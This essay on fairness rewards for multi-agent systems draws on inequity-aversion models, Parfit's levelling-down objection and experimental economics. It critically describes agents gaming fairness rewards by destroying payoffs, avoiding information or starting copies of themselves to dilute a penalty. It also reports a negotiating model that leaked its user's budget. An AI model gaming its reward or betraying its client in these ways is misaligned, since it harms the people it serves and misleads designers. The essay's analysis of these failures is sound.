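Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, simulated a repeated ultimatum game in which one agent always proposes and the other always responds. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder picks one of the same three numbers as the lowest offer it will accept. Each agent knows what both did in the previous round. Both receive a fairness bonus $r$ whenever their payoffs are equal, and each chooses the action with the highest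 value of

$$(1-\omega)\,Q_P + \omega\,Q_F$$

where $Q_P$ is its estimate of the money that will follow, $Q_F$ is its estimate of the bonuses that will follow, and $\omega$ is the weight on fairness.

Even with no weight on fairness, both agents chose 0.5 about 85 percent of the time. As the weight $\omega$ rose, the proposer offered half more often, until it almost always did. The responder's behaviour was less regular. With a bonus of 0.2, it mostly demanded 0.5 at $\omega = 0.2$, mostly settled for 0.3 at $\omega = 0.5$, and mostly demanded 0.5 again at $\omega = 0.8$.

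Zhang and colleagues interpret the middle case as forgiveness and the last as a renewed commitment to fairness. A calculation for a single round suggests that the strict responder in the last case may instead refuse because destroying the money earns it a bonus. The agents act at random one percent of the time, so a proposer that normally offers half will occasionally offer 0.3. Accepting gives the responder 0.3 in money and no bonus, which is worth $0.3(1-\omega)$. Refusing leaves both agents with nothing, which counts as an equal outcome, so the responder earns the bonus, worth $0.2\omega$. Accepting is therefore worth more at $\omega = 0.5$ (0.15 versus 0.10), but refusing is worth more at $\omega = 0.8$ (0.16 versus 0.06).

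At $\omega = 0.2$, accepting is also better within the round, but a strict threshold can deter low offers. Proposers with a low weight on fairness tended to offer 0.3 after seeing a low threshold, so a responder that accepted low offers would get more of them. A strict threshold no longer serves this purpose once the proposer offers half regardless of the threshold.

When $\omega$ approaches 1, money stops affecting the agents' choices. The proposer offers half. A responder with a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 accepts, and one with a threshold of 0.8 refuses, but the fairness bonus is at its maximum in all three cases. The three thresholds appeared about equally often, so both agents got no money in roughly a third of the rounds. A programmer who monitored only the bonus would not notice this loss.

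The willingness to destroy can still raise offers by acting as a threat. In a second version, the proposer was rewarded only for money and saw only its own last offer, while the responder was still rewarded for both money and fairness. Both agents settled on 0.3 when the responder put little weight on fairness and on 0.5 when it put more. But part of the difference between the two versions comes from what the proposer could see, because even with no weight on fairness, the second version produced low offers while the first mostly produced equal ones.

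The Fehr-Schmidt function includes the agent's own money, which prevents the extreme case as long as the guilt parameter $\beta$ is below 1. Suppose an agent has 10 and the other player has 4. With $\beta = 1.2$, keeping the 10 gives the agent a utility of 10 − 7.2 = 2.8, while burning 6 gives it a utility of 4. The agent therefore burns 6, and nobody ends up with more money. At exactly $\beta = 1$, burning any amount up to 6 gives the same utility of 4, so noise in training could determine how much the agent destroys. The limit is the same in a larger group, since burning a dollar reduces the agent's lead over every poorer player by a dollar. A programmer can also cross the limit unintentionally by applying the penalty to running sums, which penalises the agent repeatedly for the same lead.

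Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection, a name from Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997). If a disaster took from the better-off everything they have beyond what others have, it would help nobody, but anyone who believes that inequality is bad in itself would have to regard it as in one way an improvement. Parfit points out that most egalitarians are pluralists, who also value people being better off and can therefore call the disaster bad overall. The objection is that the disaster would not be good in any way. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection.

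An agent that maximises a pluralist reward, which counts both equality and average payoff, can still raise its score by destroying payoffs. In one of Parfit's examples, everybody could be at 150, or half could be at 199 and half at 200. Someone who cares only about equality prefers the first outcome, and most pluralists prefer the second. Suppose the reward is the average payoff minus $w$ times the gap between the two halves. It ranks the second outcome higher for any $w$ below 49.5. But destroying one unit of payoff for everybody in the richer half lowers the average by 0.5 and the gap by 1, which raises the reward whenever $w$ is above 0.5. With $w = 10$, the reward would rank the two outcomes as most pluralists do, but an agent maximising it would still level down.

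Minimising inequality alone is more useful as a benchmark than as a reward. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses it as one extreme for comparing policies, with total welfare as the other, and describes it as most useful where balance matters more than efficiency.

The best available fix is to replace the penalty on gaps with a welfare function that never falls when somebody gains and nobody loses. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) calls this property efficiency and lists it with two others: equity, which favours the worse-off, and impartiality, which treats all agents alike. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same three requirements and notes that a plain sum generally fails equity. The generalised Gini function meets all three. With weights of 2/3 on the poorer player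 and 1/3 on the richer, an equal split of the money in the ultimatum game scores 0.5, a split of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.43, and a refusal scores 0.

The cost is that an agent with this reward accepts any offer in a single game, as an altruistic one does.

A reward equal to the smallest payoff does not reward destruction, but it also does not discourage destruction that leaves the smallest payoff unchanged. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a refinement called leximin, which the generalised Gini function approaches as each weight becomes vastly larger than the next. Leximin compares the smallest payoffs first and, if they are equal, compares the next smallest, so it ranks (5, 100, 100) above (5, 5, 5).

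### Payoffs in different units

Suppose an agent with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ chooses between (4, 4) and (6, 1), where the first number is its own payoff. The equal outcome is worth 4 and the unequal one 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, so it chooses the equal one. Recording the other player's payoffs in units a tenth of the size changes the same two outcomes to (4, 40) and (6, 10). These are worth −32 and 2, so the agent now chooses the second, even though the actual payoffs are the same as before.

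The straight-line function still works if the programmer multiplies everyone's payoffs by the same number. It becomes a problem when the payoffs have no common unit, as when one agent's reward is parcels delivered and another's is minutes saved. The programmer can't work out the right conversion rate from an agent's behaviour, because multiplying all of its rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best for it.

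Economists have long had the same problem when comparing people's welfare. A woman's choices show which outcomes she prefers, but not whether a gain matters more to her than a different gain matters to her neighbour. Parfit avoids the problem by stipulating that each unit in his examples is a roughly equal benefit, so a person who rises from 99 to 100 gains about as much as one who rises from 9 to 10. Equal amounts of money aren't equal benefits, because the same sum usually does more for someone who has less. He also doubts that precise comparisons of people's well-being are possible even in principle, and uses the numbers only to show which differences are large.

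People can exploit the choice of unit used to measure fairness. In the chip experiment mentioned earlier, Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, found that offers generally followed a self-serving definition of fairness. If chips are worth three times as much to the proposer, the proposer can call an equal split of the chips fair and take three quarters of the money. If the chips are worth more to the responder, the proposer can argue for an equal split of the money and keep most of the chips. A company that reports its own payoffs to a fairness-minded agent can also choose the unit that favours it.

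Using the product of the payoffs as the reward solves part of the problem. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) writes it as a geometric mean, so an outcome scores 4 when everyone gets 4. The harmonic mean, which is the constant-elasticity function with equal weights and an exponent of −1, is less reliable.

| Score | (4, 4) | (6, 1) | Rescaled: (4, 40) | Rescaled: (6, 10) |
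|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr-Schmidt utility of the first player | **4** | 3.5 | −32 | **2** |
| Geometric mean | **4** | 2.4 | **12.6** | 7.7 |
| Harmonic mean | **4** | 1.7 | 7.3 | **7.5** |

Like the product, the geometric mean ranks the outcomes the same way in both units.

But ranking outcomes by the product of the payoffs depends on where each player's zero is set. Adding 10 to the second player's payoffs turns (4, 4) and (6, 1) into (4, 14) and (6, 11). The products change from 16 and 6 to 56 and 66, which reverses the ranking. Bargaining theorists usually set zero at what each person would get if the talks failed. This gives the programmer a zero point but takes existing advantages as given, so a landlord with ten other applicants and a tenant with nowhere else to go would both start at zero.

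### Who belongs in the comparison

A penalty on gaps also depends on which people the agent compares itself with. The table shows the utility of an agent that has 8 points and the same parameters as before. The agent's position and its partner's stay the same in every row.

| Reference group | Utility |
|---|---|
| A partner with 4 | 6 |
| The partner and someone with 0 | 5 |
| The partner and someone with 20 | 1 |
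| The partner and eight others with 8 each | 7.8 |

In the last row, dividing by the number of other players cuts the weight on the partner's gap to a ninth. An agent could use this to shrink its penalty for earning more than its partner if it could start copies of itself with the same payoff and its code counted each copy as a member of the group.

Leaving people out of the fairness comparison can do more harm. Suppose two agents negotiating for companies must choose between a plan that gives each company 6 and the neighbours of a shared site nothing, and a plan that gives all three parties 5. If the agents count only the companies, neither plan has a gap in payoffs, so both agents prefer the first. If they also count the neighbours, the first plan is worth 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 to each company, after the penalty for inequality, and the second is worth 5.

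Laboratory behaviour is a poor guide to whose payoffs a fairness reward should count. Proposers in the three-player ultimatum game gave little to the receiver who had no vote, and responders did not refuse offers on that person's behalf. Fehr and Schmidt expect social context, closeness and how noticeable somebody is to influence whom people compare themselves with. That may describe human comparisons accurately, but it doesn't justify a programmer ignoring people who are distant or easy to overlook.

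Some moral theories are intended to require equality only among certain people. On one view that Parfit discusses, only those who helped to produce something have a claim to an equal share of it, which leaves out children, future generations and people too disabled to contribute. Other views require equality within a community but don't include outsiders, although the greatest inequalities are between communities. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself is likely to include everyone, even two populations that don't know each other exist. A designer who counts "the agents in this environment" by default takes a side in this dispute, usually without having considered it.

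A reasonable rule is to include everybody whose payoff the decision could change, since no formula can make up for leaving out an affected person. Including unaffected people does no harm under the product, because each one multiplies the score of every option by the same positive number and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, including them can change the ranking, because the gaps between the agent's payoff and theirs change whenever the agent's payoff does.

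### Gains from appearing poor

Outside the laboratory, an agent may have to rely on what others report about their payoffs, and a fairness reward gives them a reason to understate those payoffs.

Suppose an agent with a guilt parameter of 0.6 has 10 points and another player has 6. The agent gives away 2, and both have 8. If the other player hides 4 points and claims to have only 2, the agent gives away 4. The agent then has 6 and believes that they are equal, but the other player really has 10, which is 2 more than it would have had by telling the truth.

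The incentive grows with the size of the group if a planner equalises everyone's holdings. When one of $n$ people hides an amount $h$, the planner sets the common level $h/n$ too low but gives the liar $h$ extra to reach it, for a gain of

$$h - \frac{h}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,h$$

A player gains 50 cents for each dollar they hide in a pair, and 90 cents in a group of ten. Appearing poor also protects them from envious agents, who pay to fine anyone richer than themselves.

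Equity considerations suggest that a proposer will keep more if the responder knows the proposer needs money, and that the responder will agree, as Oppewal and Tougareva observe in *A three-person ultimatum game*. A purely rational proposer in need would keep less, to reduce the risk of ending up with nothing. If responders do make allowances for need, a proposer who can fake need gains by doing so.

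A player can also hide the size of the sum. *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game* (Goerg, Güth and colleagues, 2008) used a three-player ultimatum game with this kind of asymmetric information. In an invented example, only the proposer knows whether there are 12 or 24 dollars to divide. With 24 dollars, she can offer the other two 4 each, as if splitting 12 equally, and keep 16. A responder with $\alpha = 1$ who believes the total is 12 thinks the three payoffs are equal, expects a utility of 4 and accepts. The true utility is 4 − 6 = −2, so the responder would have refused if they had known the total.

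In the working paper *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Güth and van Damme (1993) varied what the responder could see in the three-player game with a powerless receiver. When responders saw only their own share, proposers gave the receiver close to the minimum the rules allowed. When responders saw only the receiver's share, proposers gave responders less on average than they gave the receiver. Güth and van Damme concluded that people obey a fairness norm well only where somebody can monitor them. A learning agent would have the same incentive to be fair only in what its reward measures and greedy in everything else.

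The obvious fix is to measure payoffs directly or audit reports. In the first example, an undetected lie gains 2. If the agent checks one report in five, and a liar who is caught gets only the honest transfer and pays a fine, the fine must be above 8 to make lying unprofitable. Auditing works only if it can discover the truth. Estimating other agents' rewards from their observations and actions, as in the Cleanup experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, removes the need for reports, but other agents could then learn to act as if they were doing badly.

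If none of this is possible, an agent can equally divide something it can observe, such as hours of machine time, though equal hours may still leave some people better off than others.

### An agent that divides its client's money

Every function with a term for the agent's own payoff assumes that the agent has one, but a program that negotiates a phone bill or the sale of a bicycle has nothing at stake. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for such agents, points out that the user entrusts the agent with private information, a stake in the outcome and the authority to make binding agreements. The law already covers much of what an agent owes the person it represents, whom lawyers and economists call the principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that AI researchers have neglected the conflict between loyalty to the principal and helpfulness to the other party, because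 most tests of agents involve only one user and a set of tools.

A programmer could treat the client as the self in the Fehr-Schmidt function, so that the agent uses the client's payoff in place of its own. The argument for this is that clients have views about fairness too. A woman selling a bicycle to a neighbour may not want the highest price she could get, and a faithful representative should bargain as she would.

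But the parameters must then be the client's own. Suppose that a deal creates 100 dollars of gain to divide, and that the agent uses $\alpha = 1$ to penalise getting less than the other side and $\beta = 0.6$ to penalise getting more. If it could secure 70 for the client, it would still choose an equal split, because 70 − 0.6 × 40 = 46 is less than 50. If the other side makes a final offer of 30, the agent refuses, because 30 − 1 × 40 = −10 is less than the 0 it gets from no deal. A client who cares only about money loses 20 dollars because of $\beta$ in the first case and 30 because of $\alpha$ in the second.

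The agent could instead judge as an impartial spectator, using a welfare function that gives the same score when the two parties swap places. This makes sense for an arbitrator, a public agency or a marketplace that serves both buyers and sellers. The result doesn't depend on who hired the agent, and nobody has to decide whose envy to count.

But a client with an impartial agent would do badly against an opponent with a partisan one. With the generalised Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the impartial agent gives up the 70 dollars for an equal split, then accepts 30 if the other side insists. If the welfare function covers what people own as well as what the deal creates, the agent could be even more generous. Acting for a buyer with 1,000 dollars against a seller with 200, it would want to overpay by 400.

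The agent could instead treat fairness as a limit on how it serves the client. It would seek the best deal for the client that involves no deception and leaves the other side with at least a set minimum. With a minimum of 20, the three approaches give these results.

| Approach | Could secure 70 of 100 for the client | Final offer of 30 to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Client as the self | Chooses 50 | Refuses |
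| Impartial spectator | Chooses 50 | Accepts |
| Loyal within limits | Takes 70 | Accepts |

Anthropic takes a similar position in its document on how Claude models should behave. The document distinguishes between the people the model acts for and others whose interests it should still consider. In a negotiation, the model should be "honest and considerate" towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

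*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent without loyalty can harm its user. If a seller asks how flexible the buyer is on price, an honest and helpful answer weakens the buyer's position. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. When giving financial advice, it changed its recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency. An agent that gives way to such claims would probably also believe a counterparty who pretended to be poor.

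To train loyalty, Huang and colleagues reward progress on the client's task and subtract half a point for each point of exploitable information that an opponent can recover from the reply. The reward doesn't include the other side's payoff. Separately from the reward, they limit what the agent may withhold and give legal and safety obligations priority. Training reduced leakage in single replies by 31 to 44 percentage points for models with 8 billion parameters. This is evidence that developers can train discretion, but it doesn't show that the resulting deals are fair.

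For an agent that represents one party, limits on loyal service seem the best default. They leave the client's money under the client's control, and they require the agent to know much less about the other side than a penalty on unequal outcomes would. The main objection is that they restrain conduct more than they equalise results. Even if every agent bargains loyally and honestly, most of the gain may still go to whoever has the better alternatives or the more capable agent. Raising the minimum would counter this, but each increase makes the agent more like a mediator.

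It may also be unclear who the client is. When a shop uses a language model to handle refunds, the shop and the customer are on opposite sides, but Anthropic's document counts both as principals. In a genuine conflict, the model should generally follow the shop's instructions, unless that would mean actively harming customers or deceiving them in ways that damage their interests. A refund agent could therefore apply a strict returns policy, but it could not tell a customer that no refund is available when one is.

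## Setting the numbers from human data

The weights in a fairness term need values, which a programmer can take from experiments on people instead of inventing them. But experimenters observe only choices, so they have to infer a person's envy parameter $\alpha$ and guilt parameter $\beta$ from them.

### Recovering the weights from choices

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game refuses 2 out of 10 but accepts 3. An offer of 2 leaves a gap of 6, so accepting it is worth $2 - 6\alpha$. Refusing is worth 0, so $\alpha$ must be at least 1/3. An offer of 3 leaves a gap of 4, so accepting it is worth $3 - 4\alpha$, and $\alpha$ can be at most 3/4. Offers in smaller steps would narrow this range.

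This method is less precise for very envious people. Someone who refuses 4 and accepts 5 has an $\alpha$ of at least 2, but their choices don't give an upper limit, because an equal split has no gap between the two players' payoffs. Someone who accepts every offer may have an $\alpha$ of zero, or a negative one if they like to see the other player do well.

To measure guilt, experimenters need choices in which the person is ahead. The ordinary dictator game shows only whether $\beta$ is above or below 0.5. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, used a more informative version with 21 choices. In each, the dictator could take £20 and leave the other player nothing, or choose an equal payment for both, which ranged from £0 to £20. Taking the £20 is worth $20 - 20\beta$, and an equal payment of $x$ is worth $x$. A dictator who takes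 the £20 when both could have had £11, but chooses equality at £12, is indifferent at about £11.50. This gives

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{11.5}{20} = 0.425$$

Some people don't switch at a single point. They might refuse 3, accept 2 and refuse 1. Blanco and colleagues dropped 11 of their 72 participants for this reason. A logit choice model can keep such people by treating choices as noisy. If accepting is worth $U$ and refusing is worth 0, the model gives the probability of accepting as

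$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda U}}$$

where a higher $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. For a responder with $\alpha = 0.5$, accepting 2 is worth −1 and accepting 3 is worth 1. With $\lambda = 1$, this responder accepts the two offers 27 and 73 percent of the time. With $\lambda = 3$, the figures are 5 and 95 percent. The economist searches for the values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ that make the observed choices most probable.

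The parameter $\lambda$ describes human error, so a programmer who copies $\alpha$ into a reward has no reason to copy $\lambda$. But the estimate of $\alpha$ depends on the value assumed for $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the most likely $\alpha$ for a responder who refuses 2 and accepts 3 is about 0.55. If the responder never makes mistakes, every value between 0.33 and 0.75 fits equally well.

Both methods also assume that the person has a Fehr-Schmidt utility function. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 to punish a greedy proposer will get an $\alpha$ above 1/3 even if unequal payoffs don't in themselves bother them.

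### The original distribution of types

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a set of values in 1999, based on the ultimatum experiments available then.

| Percentage of people | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Lowest share accepted | Share offered as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.6 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

The values of $\alpha$ come from rough proportions of responders who insist on a quarter, a third or nearly half of the money. The values of $\beta$ come from proposers' offers, assuming that proposers know how responders behave. Ninety percent of these responders accept an offer of 1/3, which earns a selfish proposer 0.60 on average. All of them accept an offer of 4/9, which earns 0.56. The second offer is better only for a proposer whose $\beta$ is above about 0.235. Proposers who offer somewhat less than half therefore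 have a $\beta$ between 0.235 and 0.5, and those who offer half could have any $\beta$ from 0.5 up. Fehr and Schmidt gave the first group 0.25 and the second 0.6.

The experiments Fehr and Schmidt used didn't show how the same person behaved in both roles. When they needed to combine the envy and guilt parameters, they assumed a perfect correlation, so that the most envious people also feel the most guilt. They acknowledged this was unrealistic but said it made the analysis much simpler.

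Fehr and Schmidt then checked the distribution against other games, in what they called a crude first test. In the market game with one proposer and five competing responders, a single responder with $\alpha = 0$ is enough to drive the offer to zero. The chance of having at least one is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83 percent. In the experiment, about 80 percent of responders were willing to accept nothing or almost nothing by the last round. In the public goods game with punishment, the distribution implies that 61 percent of randomly drawn groups would contain players envious and guilty enough to enforce full contributions. In the experiment, about 80 percent of participants contributed everything.

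### The dispute over the numbers

The economist Avner Shaked attacked this exercise in a polemical pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005). He pointed out that ultimatum data cannot reveal the joint distribution of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unless the same people play both roles. The data also fit a wide range of values for each parameter, and the choice affects the model's predictions. In the market with competing responders, the model predicts a zero offer only if the proposer's $\beta$ is below 5/6. If the 40 percent of proposers who offered half had a $\beta$ of 0.84 instead of 0.6, which the data also allow, the predicted chance of a zero offer would fall from 83 to 50 percent, much further from the experimental result. Shaked concluded that the market experiment had helped to select the parameters and so could not also count as a test of them.

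The assumed correlation between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matters at least as much. If each parameter kept its distribution but the two were independent, fewer than a quarter of groups would meet Fehr and Schmidt's conditions for full contributions in the punishment game, instead of 61 percent.

In a second paper, *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, Shaked (2006) argued that the theory has so many free parameters that it can predict anything from competitive to cooperative outcomes. In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) then used the research on inequity aversion as a case study of how the field could tighten its standards. They objected that Fehr and Schmidt had tested the model against the version of the punishment game in which groups stayed together, which had higher cooperation rates. They also objected that three later papers on employment contracts used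 a different distribution, in which 60 percent of people were selfish and 40 percent had $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion*, which the same journal published in 2010. They said they had described the distribution as one they "have chosen" and had never claimed to estimate it. They used the two-type version in all three contract papers, without changing it, because the games were too laborious to solve with four types. They also defended incomplete theories that predict averages. In one contract game, the model predicted an average effort of 5.4, and participants chose 5.2. It predicted the average bonus less accurately, at 6.2 against an actual 10.4.

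Their answer on the punishment game is weaker. They said that lower contributions would not contradict the theory, because it allows equilibria with any level of contribution from nothing to everything. But that also means the high contributions in the experiment are not much evidence for the theory.

Binmore and Shaked replied in a short rejoinder that nobody had challenged their factual claims. They added that they considered social preferences real and neglected, so both sides accepted that people care about fairness.

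The critics show that the numbers in the table are illustrations rather than measurements, but Fehr and Schmidt show that some of their main results don't depend on those numbers. Proposers who compete for one responder give up the whole sum whatever their parameters, and the model predicts that contracts with a voluntary bonus will outperform contracts with a generous wage paid in advance for any mix of fair and selfish people. This may be enough to make the theory useful to an economist, but the critics' point matters more for setting a reward, because a programmer has to enter actual numbers.

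### The same people in several games

Blanco and colleagues collected the data that the original exercise lacked. Each participant played both roles in the ultimatum game, the modified dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first, and a two-player public goods game. Nobody learned any results until the end, when the experimenters paid everyone for one randomly chosen game.

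For the 61 remaining participants, the distribution of $\alpha$ was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had chosen. The distribution of $\beta$ was significantly different, with 56 percent of people at 0.5 or above rather than their 40 percent. The correlation between the two parameters was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Contrary to the model's assumption, 23 people had a higher $\beta$ than $\alpha$.

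The model predicted group totals fairly well. It predicted that the 33 people with a $\beta$ above 0.5 would offer half in the ultimatum game, and 29 people did offer half. But these were often not the same people. Only 18 of the 33 (55 percent) offered half, compared with 11 of the 26 people whose $\beta$ was below 0.5 (42 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The public goods game produced the same pattern. Contributing a pound cost the player 30 pence and reduced any lead over the other player by a pound, so nobody with a $\beta$ below 0.3 should have contributed. Twenty people had a $\beta$ below 0.3 and a similar number, 17, contributed nothing, but 13 of the 20 did contribute.

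Predictions for the group as a whole could also be wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, a second player whose partner had cooperated could get £14 by cooperating, or £17 by defecting and leaving the partner with £7. Defecting is worth $17 - 10\beta$ to the second player, so anyone with a $\beta$ above 0.3 should cooperate. Two thirds of the participants had a $\beta$ above 0.3, but only 38 percent cooperated.

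Blanco and colleagues suggest that the model captures different motives in different games, and that a person who has one of these motives strongly may not have the others. If so, a $\beta$ measured in a dictator game may poorly predict how the same person would want an agent to behave in a joint project. A programmer personalising an agent's fairness term would do better to measure the client's choices in the setting where the agent will work.

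### A few stable types

Fehr and Schmidt's reply had called for a finite-mixture analysis, which assumes that a population contains a few types and estimates each type's parameters and share of the population together. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk did this in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019), using many choices by students in Zurich. They found three types, which they called strongly altruistic, moderately altruistic and averse to being behind, but no purely selfish type. The same types were present when the students returned about three months later, and they helped to predict behaviour in other games. Estimates based on many choices are less noisy than ones based on a single switching point, which may explain the apparent conflict with the findings of Blanco and colleagues.

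*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) gives one set of envy parameters in the Fehr-Schmidt notation: −0.159 for 40 percent of people, −0.065 for 47 percent and 0.437 for 12 percent. A person with a negative value likes to see a richer player gain. The weighted average is −0.042, so an agent with the average parameter would accept any ultimatum offer. The value of 0.437, which applies to about one person in eight, implies refusing any offer below 23 percent of the money.

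### Averages and spread across studies

Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 40 articles. They gave more weight to precise estimates and accounted for the relationship between estimates from the same study. The average $\alpha$ was 0.467, with a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.302 and 0.642. The average $\beta$ was 0.331, with a corresponding interval of 0.266 to 0.396.

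An agent with the average $\alpha$ would refuse ultimatum offers below 24 percent of the sum, and the range for $\alpha$ corresponds to thresholds of 19 to 28 percent. As a dictator, the same agent would give nothing, because every value in the range for $\beta$ is below 0.5, while the average human dictator gives 28 percent. Averaging the parameters and then choosing the best action gives a different result from averaging people's actions.

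These narrow ranges describe uncertainty about the average, and the individual estimates vary far more.

| | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.467 | 0.331 |
| Unweighted average | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Lowest and highest estimates | −0.46, 4.50 | −2.12, 0.97 |
| Estimates at or below zero | 57 of 145 | 21 of 144 |
| Average from games | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Average from individual choices | 0.12 | 0.31 |

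The last two rows compare estimates from games, where a player's earnings also depend on what others do, with estimates from choices that one person makes alone. People appear much more envious in games. A player with an $\alpha$ of 0.63 would refuse offers below 28 percent of the sum, while one with an $\alpha$ of 0.12 would refuse only those below 10 percent. Nunnari and Pozzi attribute the difference to reciprocity. A programmer who takes $\alpha$ from ultimatum games and then adds a separate reciprocity term may therefore count the same motive twice.

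The difference is reversed for guilt. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people feel worse about being ahead when their own choice is the only cause.

Across studies, the envy parameter $\alpha$ was larger than the guilt parameter $\beta$ in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates, and the correlation between them was 0.04. Both results agree with those of Blanco and colleagues. Assuming that envy outweighs guilt, or that the two are correlated, is therefore a poor default for a reward.

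The averages also have weaknesses. Nunnari and Pozzi had to approximate the precision of 78 estimates because the original articles didn't report it. They found no compelling evidence that researchers had published only favourable results, but correcting for this possible bias changes the averages to 0.340 for $\alpha$ and 0.400 for $\beta$. This reverses their order but leaves $\beta$ below the level at which a dictator shares.

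### Differences between societies

About three quarters of the studies in the meta-analysis recruited college students, and most took place in Europe or the United States. Even within this sample, people in France, Italy, Spain and Turkey were more averse to being ahead than people in northern Europe and the United States. In the four-country experiment by Roth and colleagues, American and Slovenian responders refused offers significantly more often than Japanese and Israeli ones.

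The differences are larger outside industrial societies. In *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reported ultimatum games and related experiments from 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to more than half. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, most offers were low and responders almost never refused them, which implies an $\alpha$ near zero. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family to make a living. Individual traits such as age or wealth explained little of the variation in offers.

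Some responders among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, accepting 6 out of 10 is worth $6 - 2\beta$, so a responder who refuses it would need a $\beta$ above 3. Henrich and colleagues suggested, more plausibly, that accepting a large gift in these societies creates an obligation to repay it later. A programmer who fitted $\beta$ to these refusals would get an agent that destroys money to avoid having more than the other player, which is not why these responders refused.

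Seven of the British students in Blanco and colleagues' experiment did something similar, saying they would refuse offers above some level higher than half. They could be almost sure they would never receive such an offer, so they risked little money by saying this.

Marini and Ulivieri (2024) found that a country's individualism predicts prosocial behaviour in experiments, even after allowing for economic development and cultural diversity within the country. An agent that serves people in several countries therefore has no single value from human data to copy. Giving it different parameters in each country would reflect local behaviour more closely, but would also treat people in the same position differently because of where they live.

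### Choosing not to know

People's generosity can also depend on whether they have to know how their choice affects the other person. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) first gave dictators a choice between A, which paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, and B, which paid each player $5. About three quarters chose B.

In a second version, A still paid the dictator $6 and B still paid $5, but the other player's payoffs were hidden. They were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, with $5 under A and $1 under B. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half didn't. When the payoffs were the same as in the first version, most dictators chose A.

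The Fehr-Schmidt function cannot explain this. For a dictator with $\beta = 0.4$, A is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and B is worth 5 if the payoffs are as in the first version. If they are the other way round, A is worth 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 and B is worth 5 − 1.6 = 3.4. A dictator who looks can choose the better option in each case and averages 5.3, while one who chooses A without looking averages 4.8. Anyone with a $\beta$ above 0.2 should look, and anyone who really preferred B in the first version has a $\beta$ of at least 0.2.

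A likely explanation is that some people want to see themselves as fair, or to appear fair to others, more than they want a fair outcome. Not knowing lets them take the $6 without thinking of themselves as selfish. In their reply to Binmore and Shaked, Fehr and Schmidt list the wish to appear altruistic among the motives their model leaves out. Fehr and Charness (2024) assess the evidence on both self-image and social image in *Social Preferences*, a review of the field.

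An agent should not copy this behaviour. People want a fair agent because of how its choices affect others, and an agent that avoids learning those effects does just as much harm as one that makes the same choice knowingly. A programmer could cause the same avoidance by accident if the code calculates the guilt penalty only from payoffs that the agent has observed. The agent with $\beta = 0.4$ would then get a reward of 6 if it chose A without looking, because it has observed no gap, and 5.3 on average if it looked, so training would teach it not to look. To prevent this, the programmer can calculate the penalty from the true payoffs during training, or from the gap the agent should expect when it doesn't know them.

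An agent trained to imitate people's choices could also learn to avoid information, since the data would contain many examples of people doing so. The programmer therefore has to decide which human behaviour counts as fair and which is a way to avoid being fair, and experiments alone can't settle that.

### An average, a mixture or a vote

Once the programmer has an estimate for each type of person, they can give an agent the population averages. With Fehr and Schmidt's original four types, these are an $\alpha$ of 0.85 and a $\beta$ of about 0.32. Alternatively, the programmer can assign each agent one type at random, in the same proportions as in the population, or let the types vote on each decision.

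| Method | Offer of 3 out of 10 | Dividing 10 as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Average parameters | Refuses | Keeps everything |
| Mixture of types | 60 percent accept | 40 percent give half |
| Majority vote | Accepts | Keeps everything |

An agent with the average $\alpha$ refuses an offer that most people would accept, because the 10 percent of people with an $\alpha$ of 4 raise the average. The median $\alpha$ of 0.5 avoids this problem, but like the vote, it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feel.

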